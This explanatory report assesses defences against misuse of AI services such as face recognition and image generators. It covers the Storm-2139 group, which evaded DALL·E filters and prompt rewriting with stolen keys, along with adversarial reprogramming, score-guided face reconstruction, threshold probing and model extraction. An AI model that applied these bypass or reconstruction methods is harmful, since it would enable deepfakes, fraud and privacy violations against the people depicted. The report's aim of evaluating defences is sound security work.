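*Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 new plaintiffs joined a class action against Stability AI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They say that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. It is harder to say what failed in this case, because it is not clear whether those people used the companies' own websites, another firm's app or a copy of a model on their own computers.

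The difference matters because Stability AI has released versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. Someone running a downloaded copy needs no key or account, and the company cannot see or block their requests. If the images came from such a copy, access control could not have prevented them once the model was public, but if they came through an endpoint, the provider could have refused the request or banned the user.

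Open sign-up does little to establish who a customer is, so a provider that bans an abusive account can expect the same person to return with another. Microsoft says that Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation it acted against in 2023, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them, along with tools for getting past identity checks and CAPTCHAs. Microsoft does not connect these accounts with deepfakes, and an ordinary account would not have given anyone approved access to Azure OpenAI.

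RedVDS, another entry on Microsoft's list, rented cheap virtual computers to criminals, who used generative AI to pick targets and create "impersonation content" for fraud. Microsoft links the service to about $70 million in reported US losses since March 2025. Microsoft does not say how much of the fraud involved AI, whether the content included deepfakes, or how the criminals got access to the AI tools, so it is unclear from this case whether an AI provider's access controls failed.

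None of these cases clearly matches the unscrupulous partner in Microsoft's 2019 example, a customer with valid credentials who builds a deepfake product on a face-recognition service. Microsoft's Azure contract would cover a partner who did something similar with Microsoft's image generator. It makes customers responsible for their users' actions and forbids them to work around technical limits or resell the service. Those terms give Microsoft grounds to act, but only once it learns what the partner is doing.

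### Would anyone notice a reprogramming attack?

Storm-2139 used DALL·E for its original task, turning text into pictures. According to the complaint, the group's software changed settings in the requests and tried to stop the service from rewriting users' prompts, while users looked for wording that the filters would miss. Nobody trained an adversarial program or gave the model's outputs a new meaning, so this was not adversarial reprogramming, although Microsoft's description sounds like it. Microsoft wrote in February 2025 that members "altered the capabilities of these services", and a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, repeats the claim in similar words.

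Incident databases are a poor guide to how often strict reprogramming happens, because they can include only cases that someone has noticed and made public. Storm-2139 was fairly easy to notice because the prompts were in plain language, the pictures were obviously forbidden, and the keys turned up on a message board. The customers whose keys the group stole also had a reason to complain.

An attacker who reprogrammed an image classifier would leave much less evidence. The outputs would be ordinary labels such as "tiger shark", and only the attacker would know what they meant. The inputs might look odd, but filters like those on Azure OpenAI screen for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a patterned border around a brain scan contains none of these. If the attacker paid for the queries, the provider would not lose money either.

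The same is true of someone who misuses a face-recognition service through ordinary requests. A request to compare two photographs looks the same whether the customer is checking a passport or choosing the most convincing of several fakes. The provider returns a similarity score, and any harmful picture is made elsewhere.

Training an adversarial program through an endpoint would be easier to spot than using a finished one, because training takes many similar queries. A provider would have to look for that pattern while it still had the records. Azure OpenAI, for example, kept prompts and results for up to 30 days, and some approved customers could turn off this storage.

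Even a provider that caught the attacker might close the account without publishing the case, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried it. A better reason to think such attacks are rare is that attackers can usually use a free model instead.

Storm-1152's business resembled the CAPTCHA-solving scheme that Elsayed and colleagues had imagined, but Microsoft attributes it only to automation and "AI-assisted techniques". Microsoft's description is too vague to rule out a reprogrammed classifier, though a program built to solve CAPTCHAs would have been the simpler choice.

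## Which defences work against which kind of misuse?

Limiting who can call a face-recognition service is the best defence against an unknown developer who wants to build a deepfake app on it. It does little against a thief who has copied a customer's key, or against an approved customer who extracts more from the outputs than the provider intended. Returning less information can help with that extraction, but researchers have measured the effect of only a few such limits, mostly on their own models.

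In Microsoft's 2019 guide, Marshall and colleagues list the relevant defences under several threats. For reprogramming, they list mutual authentication and access control, closing the offender's account, and a service-level agreement for fixes. For model inversion, which includes hill climbing, they recommend access control, rate limits on queries, checking every input before it reaches the model, and returning only what callers need. For model stealing, they add rounding the scores. The reprogramming list is too narrow because it omits query limits and score rounding, although an attacker who trains an adversarial program through an endpoint also needs thousands of queries and detailed scores.

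The service-level agreement sets a deadline for fixing a problem. Once it is fixed, the team checks that nobody can reproduce it. This suits a badly configured endpoint better than a reprogrammable network, which has no established fix. In the 2018 experiments, adversarial training made almost no difference to how well reprogramming worked.

### Who may call the service

In mutual authentication, the caller and the service each prove their identity to the other, usually with cryptographic certificates. This is stronger evidence of identity than an API key. Neither method shows what the customer intends to do with the service, so some providers also vet their customers.

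Microsoft has had strict rules of this kind for its Face service since June 2022, two and a half years after it warned in its guide about weak controls on a facial recognition API. Under the policy in Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, existing customers had a year to apply for approval, and those without it lost access to facial recognition on 30 June 2023.

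Microsoft now accepts only customers and partners who work directly with its account teams. They must register and choose a use from an approved list, and Microsoft decides at its "sole discretion" whether to admit them. It may later ask them to verify their details again. Microsoft approves six commercial uses:

- testing whether a live person is present
- verifying someone's identity
- letting people through doors without a card
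- personalising shared devices
- finding duplicate or blocked users
- searching film and television archives

Public bodies have a longer list, which includes finding missing people. Neither list includes making synthetic pictures. Customers can still find faces, measure head pose and blur faces without registering. A deepfake maker could use the first two to prepare pictures, but free software can do the same.

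These rules do stop small developers. In *Unable to query Azure AI face API*, a Microsoft forum post, Swarnkar (2025) describes getting an error after requesting a face identifier. The message led to an application form that required a company email address, which Swarnkar did not have. An unknown builder of deepfake apps would face the same obstacle, and so do hobbyists with harmless projects.

Larger firms can pass on their access. Since April 2023, Microsoft has let software vendors issue tokens that open the restricted features to their clients, who skip the formal approval process. Microsoft therefore depends on vendors to choose their clients well, although Microsoft engineers had described an unscrupulous partner as one of the dangers in 2019. Criminals already resell access to language models in this way. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security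 research on language models sold as services, cites a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets. Some used public APIs with prompts that defeat the safeguards, and others used uncensored models.

An approved customer could also lie about its purpose. The registration rules mention no check that a customer's queries match the use it chose. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* requires customers to arrange meaningful human oversight and "strong technical limits on inputs and outputs". Because customers run these safeguards themselves, the safeguards may prevent accidents at a careless company but may not stop a dishonest one.

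Vetting customers doesn't stop someone who steals a key, as the Storm-2139 case showed, because the vetting ends once the customer has the key. A better defence is to check where each request comes from. Since August 2025, customers of Microsoft's liveness test have been able to block calls from the public internet, so a stolen key should be useless outside their own network. Microsoft also added a risk assessment, based partly on IP addresses, that flags possibly fraudulent sessions. Its announcement gives no figures for how much abuse either measure prevents.

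Amazon relies on its contract instead. AWS requires Rekognition customers to obtain any necessary consent from the people in their pictures, so a deepfake maker who uploaded photographs of a stranger would probably be in breach. Its terms also forbid customers from extracting the model, or using the service's output for the express purpose of training another one. Police departments may not use face comparison in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. But the terms for AI services don't require customers to register for Rekognition, and they don't list approved uses for it. A new customer can start comparing faces without explaining why, and AWS can enforce the contract only after it learns of a breach.

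### What the service returns

Rounding the scores a service returns should hinder attacks that compare two nearly identical pictures. If a small change to a picture raises its score from 0.8312 to 0.8337, an attacker who sees four decimal places knows that the change helped. If the service rounds to two places, both scores are 0.83 and the attacker can't tell. Honest customers lose little, since most have no use for the extra digits, as Marshall and colleagues point out. But the attacker can make larger changes in response.

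*Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (Mansourifar and Shi, 2020) tested a reconstruction attack on Betaface, an online face-recognition service. Earlier work had found that rounding the scores could defeat gradient-based reconstruction attacks. This attack instead assembled faces from separate features, like a police composite. It had 100 eyes, 73 lips, 50 brows, 34 noses and smaller numbers of other features, enough for about 31 billion different faces. A program tried random combinations, using Betaface's scores to guide the search. Rounding may not stop this kind of search, because swapping a whole nose can change the score by more than rounding hides.

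The best score kept rising, and Mansourifar and Shi conclude that rounding cannot stop a random search. Their evidence is thin, because they report only three targets and do not compare levels of rounding. To judge the likeness, they had Betaface describe each face by 17 characteristics, such as gender, beard and glasses. The reconstructed faces agreed with their targets on 12, 9 and 15 of these. But the characteristics are a poor test of whether the search found the right person, because the third reconstruction also agrees with the first target on 15 and with the second on 11, more than the faces made for those targets.

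Adler found in 2004 that rounding slows hill climbing without preventing it, which supports the same conclusion, although that work concerns much older recognisers. Rounding should matter even less to the attacks that use 100 fixed pictures, because they depend on the overall size of each score, and rounding to two decimal places changes a score by at most 0.005.

Mansourifar and Shi propose giving the attacker false scores. They use a face detector to rank each submitted picture against six random photographs of real people. If the picture ranks too low, the service treats it as a composite and returns a match score of 100%, which misdirects the attacker's search. In their tests, this made the reconstructed faces resemble the targets much less. The defence would be dangerous in a service that controls logins, though, because a crude composite would count as a perfect match.

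Returning only a label removes more information than rounding does, but how well it protects a model depends on the task. When AReS received only the name of the top category, the customer did worse than without the service. By contrast, *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* reports that copies of a model that classifies molecules were 76.5% accurate when trained on its full scores and 73.5% when trained on its labels. That task has only two possible answers, so the full scores gave little information beyond the labels.

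Returning only labels does not rule out reprogramming either. Ye, Chen and Liu adapted digit-reading networks to tell odd numbers from even ones, and those networks returned only labels. However, their attacker had only four rotations to choose from, and training a border with thousands of adjustable values from labels alone would be much harder.

A face-comparison service can return only yes or no, just as a classifier can return only a label. This gives hill climbing little information. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can then only try master faces, which rarely succeed against a single account. But making master faces requires scores from the same service, so a bank that hides its scores is less protected if its supplier sells them to anyone who signs up.

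Yes-or-no answers would also prevent honest customers from sorting photographs by similarity, or from setting a strict threshold for identity checks and a looser one for a photo album. A provider could let customers choose the threshold and still hide the score, but then an attacker could submit the same pair of faces repeatedly with different thresholds. By halving the range each time, the attacker could find a score from 0 to 100 to about the nearest whole number in seven queries.

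Some language-model providers have already restricted access to log-probabilities, which show the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. They did so after an attack, described by Zhou and colleagues, used log-probabilities to recover one layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20.

Providers can also withdraw an output. In 2022, Microsoft retired its estimates of emotion, gender and age, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. This also removed the kind of output that SnatchML uses to identify people. If a provider needs to keep such an output, making it coarser can reduce the leak, as the experiment with gaze zones showed.

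### How the provider watches queries

In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) propose that providers look for patterns of use that suggest a customer is misusing a service. They present these patterns as grounds for closer scrutiny and discuss the legal and technical difficulties of monitoring customers.

The simplest pattern is a large number of queries. The table shows how long some published attacks would take if a provider allowed one query per second.

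| Attack | Queries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| BlackVIP on CLIP, ten image collections | 754 million | 24 years |
| Reconstructing one face from ArcFace scores by repeated search | 50,000 | 14 hours |
| BAR on Microsoft Custom Vision, one run | 10,230 | 3 hours |
| AReS on GPT-4o, satellite photographs | 160 | Under 3 minutes |
| Forging one face with 100 fixed pictures | 100 | Under 2 minutes |

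A limit of one query per second would make the largest experiments impractical but barely affect the others. Busy customers also need much higher limits. An attacker with several accounts or stolen keys could split the queries among them.

A provider can also look for queries that resemble each other, since hill climbing and BAR both involve sending long series of nearly identical pictures. The 2026 paper on graph models describes a defence, ADAGE, which tracks the diversity of incoming queries across sessions and blocks patterns typical of copying. ADAGE requires logs and cannot respond until it has processed enough queries, so an attacker can learn something before then.

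Batches fixed in advance are harder to detect because no picture depends on the answer to an earlier one, so the attacker can send the pictures in any order, days apart, mixed with ordinary requests. The provider's best clue might be that the same 100 pictures return for every new victim, but the attacker could prepare a new set. Single-pass copying leaves even less to notice, because AReS sends each photograph once, unaltered, as any customer with a small collection to classify would. Similarly, Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker who develops adversarial examples on a local model may leave no trace in the provider's traffic.

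Checking each input separately has limits too. A face service could reject any picture without a clear face, which would stop the crudest adversarial programs, such as a bright frame around some white squares. The check would not stop a reconstructed face, which is a valid input, and it might miss a faint program hidden in a real photograph.

Filters are more useful when the content itself is forbidden. Zhou and colleagues describe Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a language model's requests and answers. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, no participant found a universal way past a protected prototype. An improved version increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. Image generator providers can screen for sexual images in a similar way. But a request to compare two ordinary portraits contains nothing to filter. AWS's terms mention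 automated abuse detection for Bedrock, its generative model service, but the terms specific to Rekognition do not.

### How the developer builds the model

A developer can try to make a model less useful for tasks other than its original one. This cannot prevent plain misuse of a face recogniser, because the deepfake maker wants the recogniser to do its original task well. The defence could help with a model that estimates something else, such as emotion, but reveals identity as a side effect.

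Ghorbel and colleagues tested two defences of this kind against SnatchML. For the first, compression, they trained narrower versions of each network and chose the one with the best balance of size and performance on the original task. The clearest success was ResNet-9 at a tenth of its normal width. Its accuracy at recognising emotions fell only from 93.7% to 93.5%, while the share of Olivetti faces that an attacker could identify from its scores fell from 23.2% to 14.4%. With access to the network's internal features, the attacker's success fell from 47.9% to 35.9%. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time, so the compressed model still leaked a good deal about identity.

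Compression worked less well elsewhere. On CK+, ResNet-9 leaked as much through its features after compression as before. On chest X-rays, compressing ResNet-9 reduced an attacker's accuracy at recognising the type of pneumonia from 76.4% to 54.1% using scores, but only from 78.7% to 75.6% using features. Compressing the small convolutional network made the attack on its scores slightly more accurate.

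The second defence, meta-unlearning, requires the developer to name the unwanted task in advance. Training lowers the model's error in recognising emotions, while small adjustments raise its error in recognising identity. Ghorbel and colleagues measured the effect on SnatchML, which compares outputs directly, and on a stronger attacker who trains a separate network for the unwanted task. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after unlearning.

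| Original task, unwanted task | Network | Original task | Trained attack | SnatchML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, identity | Small convolutional | 94 → 67 | 84 → 12 | 29 → 33 |
| Emotion, identity | ResNet-9 | 95 → 62 | 41 → 11 | 21 → 27 |
| Emotion, identity | MobileNet | 93 → 77 | 65 → 50 | 24 → 23 |
| Gender, ethnicity | Small convolutional | 87 → 65 | 51 → 15 | 29 → 27 |
| Gender, ethnicity | ResNet-9 | 88 → 76 | 44 → 16 | 28 → 32 |
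| Gender, ethnicity | MobileNet | 85 → 67 | 46 → 45 | 29 → 30 |

Unlearning defeated the trained attack on two of the three designs, but it had little effect on SnatchML and sometimes made that attack more accurate. It may have failed against SnatchML because the attack relies mainly on similarity already present in the pictures, which unlearning may leave intact. Unlearning also damaged performance on the original task so badly that few customers would accept the result.

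A defence published in August 2026 uses reprogramming itself to protect a model from copying. GraphRP, the method in the paper on graph models, protects networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. The owner leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds a learned disturbance to its internal values:

new value = old value + α × λ × tanh(δ)

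Here δ is the learned pattern, λ limits its size, and α works as a switch between 0 and 1. To set the switch, GraphRP measures the distance d from the structure of the submitted graph to the nearest typical structure in the owner's training data:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(d − τ)))

The threshold τ determines what counts as unusual, and γ determines how sharply α rises around that threshold. With γ = 10, a graph 0.5 below the threshold gives α = 0.007, and its answer is almost unaffected. A graph 0.5 above it gives α = 0.993 and gets a distorted answer. The defence assumes that people copying a model lack its private training data and so send unusual graphs.

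On MUTAG, a collection of molecules, GraphRP reduced the accuracy of one type of copy from 76.5% to 60.3%, compared with 71.2% for the best earlier defence. An attacker who knew about the defence and imitated the structure of ordinary graphs reached only 61.5%. But the most accurate type of copy still scored 78.2%. The protected model lost 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points of accuracy at its own task on four collections, and customers with unusual but honest inputs may get deliberately distorted answers.

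GraphRP's experiments don't cover images or adversarial programs. A similar switch might catch a picture with a strange border, because the picture differs from ordinary photographs. It would be less likely to catch the ordinary photographs that AReS sends, or realistic faces made to match a target.

### How far the evidence goes

Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test attacks under more realistic conditions than they test defences. Of 70 studies that demonstrated attacks or measured weaknesses, 45 included a service in commercial use, compared with only 15 of 50 studies of defences. Of the 20 defences meant to keep a model within its provider's rules, only five had been fully tested against attackers who adapted to the defence, seven partly, and eight not at all.

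That kind of test can change the result completely. In one study from the review, adaptive attackers got past all 12 defences they tried, with success rates above 90% against most. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported rates close to zero. The review covers only language models, so its counts do not apply to face services, but the same caution applies to defences that only their inventors have tested.

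In the table below, "tested" means an experiment or a real case provides direct evidence, even if the defence failed. "Argued" means there is good reason to expect the result but no direct measurement, and "unknown" means the evidence supports no clear expectation.

| Misuse | Who may call | What is returned | How queries are watched | How the model is built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted program | Argued: vetting keeps out strangers but not approved customers | Tested: labels alone did not stop a simple case. Unknown: rounding | Argued: training is easier to spot than later use | Tested: adversarial training failed in one experiment |
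| Reading extra information | Argued: no help if the operator is the attacker | Tested: fewer or coarser outputs reduce the leak | Argued: little help, because the inputs are ordinary | Tested: compression helps somewhat, unlearning barely affects SnatchML |
| Score-guided forgery | Argued: vetting makes scores harder to get | Tested: rounding slowed older attacks. Argued: yes-or-no answers help more | Argued: limits hinder long searches but not 100 fixed pictures | Unknown |
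| Stolen key | Tested: vetting failed against Storm-2139. Argued: network restrictions help | Argued: no help, because the thief gets what the customer gets | Argued: unusual locations or volumes may reveal the theft | Tested: filters on an image generator stopped some requests but not all |
| Abusive customer | Argued: vetting deters some, and closing accounts works only after detection | Argued: little help if ordinary scores are enough | Unknown for face services | Argued: no help when the customer wants the original task |
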